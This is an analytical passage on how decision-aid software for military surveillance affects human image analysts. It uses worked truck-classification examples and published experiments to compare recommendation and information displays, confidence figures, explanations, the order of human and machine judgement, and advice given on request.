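Rovira and colleagues published the most detailed comparison in 2007, and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe it at length. Participants in a simulated ground battle had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. The information display listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. Each recommendation was a list of all the pairings in order of priority, the top three, or the single best one. The recommendations were correct 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

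Correct recommendations improved accuracy more than the information display did. The improvement was greatest with the single best choice and smallest with the prioritised list. Reliable recommendations also made decisions faster. When the recommendations were wrong, accuracy dropped sharply with all three kinds, but not with the information display. The drop was larger when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, apparently because people stop checking for errors when they rarely see them.

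The loss with the prioritised list matters for surveillance software because a ranking can affect which items the operator examines, even though it hides nothing and can look like a modest form of help. If the village truck is third in a list of forty vehicles, the software has already ranked 37 of them as less important, and the operator may never reach them. A designer who wants a neutral list can sort it by position or time of arrival.

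Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo think the information display did no harm because people still weighed the options themselves and could see the underlying data. This may not be true of all information, since inaccurate status displays evidently also did some harm in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment. People can draw their own conclusion from a list of distances, but a status display that is wrong about the icing already contains the mistake. The description "wheeled vehicle, canvas cover, no visible markings" is more like the list of distances, and the label "military truck" is more like the mistaken status.

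### Where the errors fall

Whether a recommendation is worth having depends on how much it helps when it is right, how much it harms when it is wrong, and how often each happens. It breaks even when

share of recommendations that are correct = loss when wrong ÷ (gain when right + loss when wrong)

In an invented example, operators working alone classify 75 trucks in 100 correctly. Correct recommendations raise their score to 95 and wrong ones lower it to 35. The gain is 20 points and the loss is 40, so the recommendations make no overall difference if two-thirds of them are correct. If 80% are correct, operators score 83 overall, 8 points more than they would alone.

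Now suppose that an information display raises the operators' score to 85 in the cases where the software is right and leaves it at 75 where the software is wrong. With the same 80% accuracy, the overall score is again 83. On a supplier's chart the two designs would look identical, but they produce different mistakes:

| Errors in 100 trucks (invented example) | Recommendation | Information display |
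|---|---|---|
| Software right, operator wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Software wrong, operator wrong | 13 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 17 |

The operators catch 7 of the software's 20 errors with recommendations and 15 with the information display. If the armed force keeps an operator mainly as a check on the software, the information display is much better, although the total is the same. If it aims to sort many trucks quickly and someone else will check the important ones, recommendations might be better because they save time.

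The gain and the loss also change with the software's accuracy. Rovira and colleagues found a greater loss with the more reliable aid, so estimates from a trial with a mediocre version will understate the harm of each error after an upgrade. The upgraded version may still be better overall because it makes fewer errors, but operators who caught the old version's mistakes may not catch the new one's.

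### "Military truck, 70%"

If the truck is in clear view, the operator can check the class on this label against the number of axles, the shape of the cab and any markings. Nothing in the picture can show that the 70% figure is wrong, because that figure allows for the truck being either military or civilian.

Testing a confidence figure takes a large set of cases. The software is well calibrated at 70% if about 70 of every 100 trucks it labels "military truck, 70%" turn out to be military. Operators rarely have the records to check this themselves, so the buyer has to ask for the records, including separate results for dusk, partial cover and other conditions in which the operators will work.

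Even a well-calibrated figure can fail when the software moves to a new place, because it depends on the base rate. Suppose that the software learnt from pictures in which half the trucks were military. A figure of 70% then means that the truck's appearance is 70/30, or about 2.3 times, as likely for a military truck as for a civilian one. In the village area, where only 2% of trucks are military, the same appearance gives odds of

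20/980 × 70/30 = about 0.048

or a probability of about 4.5%. The software has analysed the picture just as well as before, but the number on the screen is now wrong by a factor of 15. The supplier can correct this if it knows the local base rate, which in a war is often a guess.

The operator may also misunderstand what a confidence figure measures. "70%" could be the system's estimate for this truck or the share of all trucks that it classifies correctly. The estimate for this truck is more useful, because an overall accuracy rate doesn't help the operator decide which labels to doubt. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) examines the idea of giving aircraft pilots a confidence display that changes over time. If a truck is half hidden by trees, the figure should rise and fall as the aircraft circles and the camera's view improves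 or worsens. If it stays at 70% throughout, the operator has reason to ask whether the software is using the new frames.

Showing the second most likely class would also help. An operator who sees "military truck 70%, civilian truck 28%" can look for features that distinguish the two. If the alternative were "bus 28%", a glance might be enough to tell them apart.

A confidence figure can also lead people to count the same evidence twice, because the figure alone does not show what evidence the software used. If an operator suspects that the truck is military because of its canvas cover, and the software based its "70%" mainly on the same cover, the figure should add very little to the operator's confidence.

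### "Recommend report as hostile"

A camera image cannot show that a truck is hostile, because that depends on who is using it and why. A recommendation also reflects a judgement about which mistake would be worse, because that affects how much evidence is needed to justify a report. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo make the general point that decision automation assigns values to the possible courses of action, while information automation typically does not.

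The operator can still check the vehicle type against the video and may see people or cargo that suggest how it is being used. But if the recommendation depends on information that isn't in the video, such as where the truck was last week or an entry in another unit's log, the operator can check it only if the interface provides that record. The operator usually can't see how possible mistakes were weighed. An operator who thinks the truck is military but doubts that it is hostile can't record that opinion on a screen that offers only "accept" and "reject".

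A better screen would separate the parts. It might show "military model, 70%; current use unknown" and offer several report wordings, including "truck of military type, no activity seen". The operator would have to choose how much to claim. Choosing takes longer than pressing "accept", which gives up some of the speed that Rovira and colleagues' participants gained from reliable recommendations. But it keeps the word "hostile" out of the log until a person has a reason to write it.

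### Showing what the system worked from

Many designers hope to keep the speed of a recommendation and reduce the harm by showing the reasoning behind it. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay from the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre, predicts that automation bias will fall greatly if the system displays the steps of a decision and makes the user criticise them and explore alternatives. The essay is an opinion piece, but part of its claim has since been tested.

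Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, examined the effect of showing people the state of the world that a system's recommendation is based on. Online participants played the commander of a craft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe, a task unrelated to surveillance. An "AI Mission Computer" gave them advice that the researchers had fixed in advance.

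Some participants began each scenario with three screens on the world state, which showed dust storms, the positions of navigation satellites and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. They judged whether conditions were safe or risky and then saw the computer's answer, which was always correct. All participants then looked at six charts of the planned trajectory, including its heating and acceleration, and decided whether to land or abort. After deciding, they saw the computer's recommendation and could change their decision. There was no time limit.

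The researchers varied how participants worked with the world state and with six trajectory charts. One group never saw the world state, another viewed screens showing it, and a third also had to answer a question about each screen. Within each group, some people only viewed the charts, while others had to mark each one "good", "bad" or "maybe". The study had two phases of 90 people each, about 15 per combination, and everyone completed ten scenarios after training. The computer's recommendation was always right in the first phase. In the second it was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions that participants had to discover for themselves.

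When the computer was perfect, seeing the world state improved people's own first decisions. People who saw it initially agreed with the computer in roughly 80% to 95% of scenarios, compared with 60% to 85% for people who did not. The final decisions were equally good, at around 90% agreement in all groups, because people who lacked the world state changed their answers once they saw the recommendation. The final scores alone would therefore not have shown the benefit of the extra screens.

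The more contact participants had with the world state, the less often they agreed with the computer's wrong recommendations. They also tended to agree more often with its correct ones. The first effect was statistically significant, but even the best-informed participants accepted roughly 40% of the wrong recommendations.

Making people mark the trajectory charts had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures of agreement. Making participants engage with the computer's output was therefore not enough, which is a problem for the essay's case for compulsory engagement. Evidence about the situation did help, but it increased mental demand and effort, which may be too much for an operator with four videos to watch.

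The comparison somewhat favoured showing the world state, because the computer failed in certain weather and only participants who saw the world-state screens could observe that weather. The experiment therefore shows the value of having the relevant evidence more than the value of any particular way of presenting it. Srivastava and colleagues also acknowledge that the task was simple, that the participants were novices who worked with the computer only briefly, and that the errors were designed so that novices could detect them.

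In the truck example, the equivalent of the Martian weather is whatever makes the software unreliable. A line such as "based on three infrared frames, lower half of vehicle hidden" shows the operator how little evidence supports the label. After a few shifts, an operator might notice that labels on half-hidden trucks are often wrong, if someone later reports what the trucks were. The frames themselves should be one click away, because the operator needs the picture to decide whether the hidden part matters. The buyer also has to find out which conditions cause errors before deciding which inputs to display, because showing the aircraft's altitude doesn't help if the software fails at dusk.

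### Explanations, on a dashboard or in conversation

An explanation also shows why the system used its inputs as it did. An experiment published in August 2026 counted right and wrong acceptances separately, unlike the earlier experiments with Israeli military personnel.

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, studied people who check for cyberattacks on drones. The participants audited alerts after an incident, using data from the drone and its network, and had no target to identify or video to watch. Their task resembles the analyst's job only in that a person must decide whether to believe a fallible classifier.

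The 57 participants, all with some experience of AI or machine learning, formed three equal groups. One saw only the software's verdict. Another could also explore the reasons on a dashboard of charts, and the third could ask about them in ordinary language and receive a written answer from a language model. Both forms of explanation drew on the same analyses, which covered four kinds of question:

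- How does a given measurement generally affect the verdict?
- Which measurements contributed most to this verdict?
- What would have to be different for the verdict to change?
- What happens to the verdict if the user alters a value?

For the truck, the answer to the second question might be that the canvas cover counted most, and the answer to the third might be that the label would change to "civilian truck" without the cover.

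All participants audited the same 20 alerts. The software was right about 14 and wrong about six. The researchers chose the alerts so that the software's stated confidence did not predict whether it was right, so participants had to rely on something else. The researchers recorded each participant's decision before and after using the interface.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
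| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Had a wrong first answer and accepted the software's correction | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Had a right first answer and kept it when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Decided correctly | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both explanations improved accuracy, but most of the improvement over the verdict-only group could have come from agreeing more often with software that was usually right. A person who accepted every verdict would have been right about 14 alerts in 20, or 70%. The conversation group scored 71% and the dashboard group 74%.

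If each decision was a simple choice between accepting and rejecting the verdict, people who saw only the verdict accepted about 76% of the correct verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones, as estimated from the published averages. The corresponding figures were about 93% and 70% for the dashboard group, and about 93% and 80% for the conversation group. By this estimate, the dashboard helped people recognise good advice but did not help them detect bad advice, and the conversation made them somewhat worse at detecting bad advice.

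The dashboard does better on this measure than in the third row of the table, where the share of people who held on to a right answer fell from 57% to 29%. The two measures can differ because the third row includes only alerts on which a person began with the right answer, and the groups may have begun with different numbers of these. The conversation does worst on both measures, but the evidence against it is thin because Nguyen and colleagues report no direct test of conversation against dashboard. With 19 people in each group and wide differences between individuals, the gap between 29% and 11% could be due to chance.

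Participants rated the conversational explanations as slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90) and reported almost equal trust in the two (4.23 against 4.20). A buyer who chose by asking operators which interface they found more helpful would probably have picked the one with more mistaken agreement.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a fluent written answer makes uncertainty less noticeable and so discourages people from looking at the data. They propose that when the software's confidence is low, the user should have to match its claim to a particular trend in the charts before confirming it. They did not test this, and the Mars experiment gives some reason to doubt it, because compulsory marking of charts had little effect. For the truck, a sensible version of this check would have the operator open the frame that shows the wheels before accepting an explanation based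 on them.

The two experiments also differed in when people saw the evidence. Participants who saw the Martian weather saw it before deciding anything about the landing, so it could shape their own view. The people auditing alerts opened the explanations after giving an answer, so the explanations could serve mainly as arguments for or against changing it. This timing, rather than the content of the evidence, may explain part of the difference in results.

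## When to show it: before or after the operator's own judgement

Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that a truck at the edge of a village is military. The interface can show that figure as soon as the truck comes into view (machine-first order) or only after the operator has recorded a judgement (judge-first order). The operator eventually sees the same video and figure either way, but the order may affect what they report.

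### How an answer seen first shapes a judgement

An operator who sees "90%" before looking closely tends to treat it as a starting value and adjust downwards for anything that looks wrong. People usually adjust too little. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in the work that named this effect anchoring, even an irrelevant number pulled people's estimates towards it.

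The figure can also affect what the operator looks for. An operator who has just read "military" looks for a canvas cover and heavy wheels, and may never look for a company name on the door. The operator may also stop searching early, because finding the cover seems to settle the question. These two effects are harder to undo than a bad starting value, because asking the operator to reconsider the number won't help if they never saw the door.

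Changing one's mind after advice is a different process, because the operator has already examined the truck unaided and has an answer to defend. The drone task of Holbrook and colleagues and the aircraft task given to the West Point cadets both measured this kind of change, as does much of the research on advice, including *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). Results from these experiments don't transfer directly to a screen that shows the label from the start, because the operator there has made no unaided judgement.

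### Measuring the pull

For judge-first order, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the operator first puts the chance of a military truck at 40%, sees the machine's estimate of 90% and settles on 65%, the weight is 25/50, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice did not change the operator's estimate, and a weight of 1 means the operator adopted the advice completely. The weight is negative when the operator moves away from the advice.

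The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. An operator who moves from 88% to 84% after seeing advice of 90% has a weight of −2, although the change is trivial. Researchers often limit such values to between 0 and 1, which Rosbach and colleagues warn can hide how far people moved.

They also report that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, when moving halfway would generally be sensible if the advice is independent and well meant. Halfway is right only when the adviser is about as accurate as the person being advised. If their errors are independent and neither set tends to be too high or too low, the best weight to give the advice is the person's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. For example, if an operator's estimates of a truck's length are typically out by 1 metre and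 the software's by half a metre, the best weight for the software's estimate is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so giving advice a high weight is not in itself a sign of bias.

When operators see the machine's output first, they make no earlier estimate to put into the formula, so testers compare two groups instead. Both groups see the same trucks, but one is shown a machine output of 90% and the other 20%. If their average judgements are 70% and 45%, the anchoring index is (70 − 45)/(90 − 20), or about 0.36. This means that each 10-point difference in the output moves the average judgement by about 3.6 points. The testers must assign the outputs at random, because trucks that the machine would actually rate at 90% will also look more military to the operators.

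If operators simply averaged their own view with the machine's, the index and the weight of advice would be equal. A gap between them on the same task would show that the order matters, either because seeing a figure early changes how operators search or because people stick to their first answer.

In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), a preprint, participants saw a number either before or after they read the background information for an estimate. The number influenced their estimates more when it came first, with an anchoring index of 0.51 compared with 0.68 when it came later. A lower value on this index means stronger anchoring, so a buyer comparing published figures should check which index the researchers used. The exact size of the effect is doubtful, because the preprint gives a standardised difference of 0.52 while its own averages and standard deviations imply nearly 0.8. Participants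 did not have to record an answer before seeing the number, so looking at the information first was apparently enough to weaken the number's influence. This suggests that a designer could hold the label back until the operator has zoomed in on the truck, without requiring the operator to enter a judgement first.

Rosbach and colleagues used a third method, asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again at least two weeks later with the help of an AI's prediction. The prediction counted for nearly as much in the later estimates as the experts' own earlier ones, and their accuracy improved overall. Some of that apparent influence may be ordinary inconsistency in the experts' estimates. If an expert's estimates of the same image vary between sessions, the first estimate predicts the second less well, and a reasonably accurate AI will seem to account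 for part of the change. A group that repeated the task without the AI would show how much of the apparent influence comes from this inconsistency.

### What happened when researchers changed the order

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), members of the public read profiles of defendants and predicted whether each would be arrested again. Some saw the algorithm's recommendation along with the question. Others made a prediction first, then saw the recommendation and could revise. The two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy or in the kinds of error they made.

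*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and did find a difference. Its method separates following the software too often or too rarely from following it on the wrong occasions. In an invented example, an operator and the software disagree about 20 trucks. Ten are in good light, where the software is right about nine. The other ten are in dusk, where the operator is right about eight. The best policy is to follow the software in good light and the operator's own judgement at dusk, which gives 17 correct answers. An operator who always follows the software gets 11, and the loss comes entirely from relying on it too much. An operator who follows it ten times, the ideal number, but picks those times without regard to the light gets about 10.

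People who judged before seeing the algorithm's advice relied on it to a more appropriate degree overall, both when they estimated a probability and when they gave a yes-or-no answer. However, they were slightly worse at telling when to rely on it. The comparison is not fully secure, because the method needs each person's unaided answer and, as Guo and colleagues describe the experiment, the group that saw the advice first never gave one for the cases they were judging. The result for that group must depend on some substitute.

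*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports the test closest to an image analyst's work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists, with a median of nine years' experience, checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI tool gave a confidence figure for every finding and added a red flag at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw these outputs with the image, and eight saw them only after making provisional diagnoses.

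| | Machine-first | Judge-first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Reported a finding with AI confidence just below the flag (55–59%) | 20% | 25% |
| Reported a finding with AI confidence just above the flag (60–65%) | 48% | 40% |
| Correct when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |
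| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

The second and third rows are the best evidence of anchoring, because the AI's confidence hardly changes between them but crossing the line adds a red flag. Reports rose by 28 percentage points across that line in machine-first order and by 15 in judge-first order. The images presumably account for most of the 15-point rise, because radiologists working in that order formed nearly all their answers before they saw any flag.

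The eight radiologists also changed very few of those answers afterwards, revising 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The judge-first results are therefore close to what radiologists would do without any AI, and a buyer who installed the tool this way would gain little from it. The group was better protected from the AI's mistakes mainly because it ignored the AI. Across all findings, the AI was correct 94% of the time, compared with 91% for the machine-first group and 90% for the judge-first group.

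The break-even rule for recommendations also applies to order. On the clearer findings, showing the AI's conclusion first gained 2 points when the AI was right and lost 4 when it was wrong, so it is the better order if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

Some of the radiologists' comments fit the idea that an early answer directs the search. One described checking whether they could "see" why the AI had read an image as it did, and others spent time looking for things they eventually decided weren't there. The early answer didn't seem to end the search sooner, since the machine-first group took just as long. It had little effect on findings that need urgent care. Radiologists reported 67% of the flagged urgent findings in machine-first order and 65% in judge-first order, compared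 with 76% and 65% of the less serious ones. If operators behave similarly, a routine label on a parked truck will get less scrutiny than an alarming one.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*, got a different result with members of the public. In the last of three experiments, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with an AI that was right in 92.5% of cases. In machine-first order, the AI's answer appeared with the photographs. In the judge-first version, people answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. (The other two experiments concerned advice on request.)

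These participants were far more willing than the radiologists to change their answers. They dropped about 59% of their wrong first answers when the AI gave the right one, but only 16% of their right first answers when the AI gave a wrong one. The table gives each type of error as a share of all decisions.

| | Machine-first | Judge-first, shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct AI answer | 5.6% | 4.0% |
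| Accepted a wrong AI answer | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same error as the AI, so saw no advice | does not apply | 1.9% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The difference in total errors was not statistically significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice reduces over-reliance but makes people reject more correct advice, yet in this experiment people rejected less of it in judge-first order. The conclusion seems to come partly from comparing how often people agreed with the advice they saw. That comparison is unfair to judge-first order because people in that order saw advice only when their own judgement already differed from it.

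When the AI was wrong, people ended up with its answer about 38% of the time if they judged first, and 28% if they saw the AI's answer first. In most of the judge-first cases, they had already made the same mistake on their own, and the interface gave them no reason to look again. The AI was wrong on only about nine pairs of photographs, so a few unusual faces could have produced much of this result.

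Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, include the effect of order in a simulation for organisations deciding whether to deploy an AI tool. An "anchor weight" pulls the final judgement towards the AI's recommendation, but only for people who see the recommendation before judging. For people who judge first, the model weights their own view and the AI's equally. That seems high compared with the usual 30% weight and the radiologists' 5% revision rate, so the model may overstate what judge-first users gain from good advice. Lehner and Yeo also wrongly claim that any weighted average of two independent judgements is on average more accurate than either alone. An equal split beats the better judge only if the other's error variance is less than three times as large.

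### What judging first costs

The obvious drawback of having operators judge first is delay. The X-ray study found none, but individual speeds varied so much, from about one minute per image to more than six, that it could easily have missed a moderate one. The radiologists who judged first did feel slower. They rated the AI's contribution to their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 when the machine went first, and found it useful for 17% of images rather than 36%. An operator watching a truck drive towards a junction has much less time than a radiologist, and typing an entry means looking away from the video. Lehner and Yeo note that working every case unaided before consulting an AI adds to the workload, but they leave this extra work out of their model.

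People may also become committed to a first error. In the face-matching experiment, participants kept 41% of their wrong answers after the AI had correctly contradicted them. Fogliato and colleagues cite research suggesting that people find it hard to reverse a decision and regret reversals more afterwards, even when they improve the results. A written record could make operators more reluctant to change their answers. In radiology, Lehner and Yeo expect reviewers to judge a missed cancer most harshly if the doctor would have found it without the AI. When an operator judges first, the log shows whether they were right before they saw the system's conclusion. An inspector will want that evidence, but it gives an operator who knows about it a reason never to change an answer.

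Judging first may also make people less likely to seek a second opinion. In the X-ray study, when radiologists reported something that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases if they had judged first and 11% if they had seen the AI's findings first. For findings that needed urgent care, the figures were 9% and 22%, although they vary widely between individuals. A disagreement with the machine may be more likely to prompt people to ask for help if they see it early, because it is easier to dismiss once they have made their own judgement.

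Finally, an operator who must enter a judgement before seeing the system's advice can enter anything to reveal it. Fogliato and colleagues' X-ray software defaulted to "no" for every answer and 0% for every likelihood, and about three-quarters of the likelihoods stayed at 0%. Most findings were absent, so many of these answers were probably sincere, but the researchers could not tell which. Careless entries also make the measurements less accurate. If an operator clicks "civilian" just to reveal the label, sees "military truck" and accepts it, the log will record a change of mind that never happened.

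A better form would start blank and offer "cannot tell" as an answer, so that operators who are unsure don't have to invent an opinion or defend one later. Supervisors could check the log for very fast entries, which would suggest that operators are clicking through the form without considering their answers.

### When the operator and the machine saw the same poor image

Operators who judge the image before they see the system's label cannot copy that label. Their judgement is still not independent of the system's, because a bad image can lead both the operator and the system to the same mistake.

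In the village with a 2% base rate, an alert was right about 27% of the time, and an operator's agreement raised this to about 60%. That calculation assumed that the operator mistook 20% of civilian trucks for military ones whether or not the software had made the same mistake. But the civilian trucks that fool the software are likely to be the ones with canvas covers, half under trees, at dusk. Suppose the operator, judging alone from the same frames, mistakes 60% of those for military and still recognises 80% of the real ones. The odds after both agree are then

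18 × 0.80 to 49 × 0.60, or 14.4 to 29.4

which is about 33%. The operator has looked honestly and without help, and agreement has added only six points.

In the face-matching data, people were more often wrong about pairs that the AI also got wrong. Before they saw any advice, they misjudged 26% of those pairs, compared with 11% of the pairs that the AI got right. Lehner and Yeo give the two extremes for a person and an AI that are each right 70% of the time. If they process the evidence identically, together they can do no better than 70%. If their errors are independent, at least one of them is right 91% of the time, although somebody still has to work out which.

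Agreement is stronger confirmation when the operator and the software have used different evidence. The operator might wait for the aircraft to circle and judge the truck from the other side, or use the daylight camera if the software used infrared. The report should then state what each judgement was based on, because "operator and system agree" suggests independent confirmation even though both may have relied on the same few blurred frames.

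### Which order suits which work

A sensible display would show an "object here" marker at once and hold back the class label until the operator has judged the object. An operator cannot classify a truck that nobody has noticed, and delaying the marker too, until the operator has searched the frame, would lose the software's main advantage in wide-area video.

For the label itself, judge-first order makes most sense when all of these hold:

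- The operator is about as accurate as the software in the conditions at hand, or knows things that the software does not.
- Accepting a wrong label would do serious harm.
- The truck will stay in view long enough for a proper look.
- Somebody further along will treat the operator's answer as a separate opinion.

Showing the software's conclusion first is better when the software is clearly more accurate than the operator, when there are many objects and little time, or when someone will check the important cases later. Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying advice in high-risk work such as passport control and showing it at once where saving time matters more. They add that with a very accurate algorithm, the bigger worry is that operators will reject correct advice. These considerations can conflict when the software is highly accurate but each remaining error is grave. The designer then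 has to estimate how many errors of each kind each order would produce.

The designer can also choose the order case by case. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that it could depend on the AI's confidence, with people giving their own judgement first on the findings the AI is least sure about. But operators will soon learn that a missing label means the software is unsure, which is itself a machine conclusion. Holding back the label on a random sample of trucks avoids this. It would take little extra time and give the unit a running record of how well its operators judge without help.

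## Advice the system volunteers and advice the operator asks for

In judge-first order, the operator always sees the software's label, but only after judging the truck. A designer can also hide the label until the operator asks for it, which makes it requested advice. Software that volunteers advice can label every truck, or only those where its conclusion differs from the operator's. In a more automated design, the software acts on its conclusion unless the operator stops it.

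### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who decides that advice is needed | Errors that go uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Silent until asked | The operator, one truck at a time | Mistakes the operator feels sure about, and vehicles the operator never noticed |
| Shown only on disagreement | The software, by comparing its answer with the operator's | Mistakes that both make, and wrong objections that the operator accepts |
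| Always shown | The designer, once, for every truck | Mistakes that both make, and wrong labels that the operator accepts |
| Acts unless vetoed | The designer, who makes the software's answer the default | Every mistake by the software that the operator does not catch in time |

If the software shows its label only when it disagrees with the operator, the operator must answer first, so this works only in judge-first order. An operator who enters "civilian truck" and sees no objection can infer that the software agrees, and may become more confident as a result. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, which used this arrangement, the AI had made the same mistake in more than a quarter of people's errors, so no objection appeared.

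If the system gives advice only when asked, a blank screen doesn't show whether it has found anything. Operators who move between this kind of system and one that volunteers advice could easily misread a blank screen, so the display should state which kind is in use.

Requests suit the class label better than the "object here" marker, because operators can't ask about a van they haven't noticed.

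### What happens when people have to ask

In *To Solicit or Not to Solicit?*, Nair, Gressel and colleagues (2025) report a large randomised study comparing help given on request with help given unasked. According to the abstract on Amrita University's site, people who received help only on request engaged with it more critically and were less likely to be misled. The researchers point out that many AI applications give unrequested help by completing the user's text.

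Showing advice only on request could reduce the number of operators misled in two ways: fewer may see wrong advice, and those who see it may be less likely to accept it. Suppose the software mislabels a truck and half of the operators who see the label accept it. If all 100 operators see it, 50 are misled, but if only 40 ask for it, 20 are misled. The whole reduction comes from fewer operators seeing the label, and the same restriction would also keep correct labels from operators who needed them.

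The finding about critical engagement suggests that something more happened in the study. To measure it, a tester would need to know what share of the people who saw wrong advice were misled by it. The comparison would still be flawed, because people who ask for advice are probably less sure of themselves than people who don't, and so easier to persuade. A tester can correct for this by recording everyone's unaided answer and confidence, then comparing people who started out equally unsure.

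Earlier work treated advice on demand as a way to make people think first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared it with making people wait for the AI's answer and with making them give their own answer before seeing the AI's. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the AI's answer with an explanation did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

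Later research on second opinions also found an advantage in letting people ask for them. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three randomised experiments in which people could see a second opinion beside an AI's recommendation. When the two always appeared together, people over-relied on the AI less often but wrongly rejected it more often. The effect was the same whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask for another person's opinion, over-reliance fell in some cases without an increase in wrongful rejections.

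That result concerns requests for a check on an AI whose answer was already visible, so it doesn't directly support hiding the software's answer until the operator asks for it. In the village truck example, the operator would request such a check by pressing a button that sends the frame to a second analyst, ideally without the software's label.

The best arrangement may also depend on what kind of mistake people are prone to. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and US. One group had no AI, another had to click for advice, a third saw advice by default, and a fourth saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. Each person faced four scenarios that tested different biases, including anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. The AI could reduce bias, but how well depended on its design and the type of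 bias. A buyer should therefore be wary of a supplier who cites success on one kind of judgement as proof that an arrangement works in general.

Giving advice only on request also fails to preserve operators' willingness to say "I don't know", which is one of their most useful answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people gave that answer less often when AI advice was available, whether they had to request it or it appeared automatically, and even when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers made them more likely to override the AI, but they still said "I don't know" less often than without AI advice.

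The form should still offer "cannot tell" after the operator has seen the software's label. Testers should compare how often operators choose it with and without the software, because a chart that counts only completed identifications could make a drop in "cannot tell" answers look like an improvement.

### Why confident people do not ask

A system that gives advice only when asked depends on operators knowing when they need help. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) examined how people decide whether to ask for it. In their first experiment, 200 American adults planned four events, such as a team retreat and a camping trip. They could click a button beside the text box to see a plan written by an AI. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each event.

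People were more likely to ask for advice when they had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. This is a reasonable way to decide if confidence follows accuracy, but an operator who is wrongly certain that a canvas cover means a military truck won't ask.

Asking for the AI's advice also made people more confident in the AI, while declining it made them more confident in themselves. Some of this increase in self-confidence may reflect the satisfaction of having finished a plan. But if it carries over from one case to the next, operators who rarely ask for advice will ask even less often and have few chances to discover a mistake.

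In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Seeing the advice made people more confident in both the AI and themselves. An operator who sounds surer after consulting the software may therefore not have learnt anything that justifies the extra confidence.

Asking for advice didn't make people check it thoroughly either. The researchers had removed one key planning step from every AI plan. Participants who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, probably because the AI's text was long, but they tended to miss important information. In the village, an operator might ask about the truck, receive a full description of it that leaves out the people unloading crates behind it, and report only what the description contains.

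### A hundred images

An invented example shows when volunteering advice to a confident operator is worthwhile. The operator classifies 100 images of trucks as military or civilian, is confident about 70 of them and gets 63 of those (90%) right. The operator is unsure about the other 30. The software is right 85% of the time on both groups, and its errors are independent of the operator's.

If the operator asks the software only about the 30 images they are unsure of, and adopts its answers, an average of 25.5 of those answers will be correct. The total is then 63 + 25.5 = 88.5 correct answers.

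Now suppose that the software also volunteers its answers on the 70 confident images, and that the operator gives way in 40% of disagreements:

- On 63 × 0.15 = 9.45 images, the operator is right and the software is wrong. Giving way on 40% of these loses 3.78 correct answers.
- On 7 × 0.85 = 5.95 images, the operator is wrong and the software is right. Giving way on 40% of these gains 2.38 correct answers.

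The net loss is 1.4, so the total falls to 87.1. The general rule for the confident images is

change in correct answers = number of images × share of disagreements in which the operator gives way × (software's accuracy − operator's accuracy)

which here is 70 × 0.40 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −1.4. The volunteered advice helps only if the software is right on more than 90% of these images, because 90% is the operator's own accuracy. Giving way less often makes the loss smaller but cannot turn it into a gain.

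This rule assumes that the operator accepts right and wrong objections equally often. In the face-matching experiment, people accepted 59% of correct objections but only 16% of wrong ones. At those rates, the operator in the example would gain 3.5 correct answers and lose 1.5, for a total of 90.5. Volunteering advice would then produce more correct answers than waiting to be asked, even though the software is less accurate than the operator on these images. To break even, the operator has to accept correct objections about 1.6 times as readily as wrong ones. That seems achievable if the operator can look at the truck again, but much less so if it has driven away.

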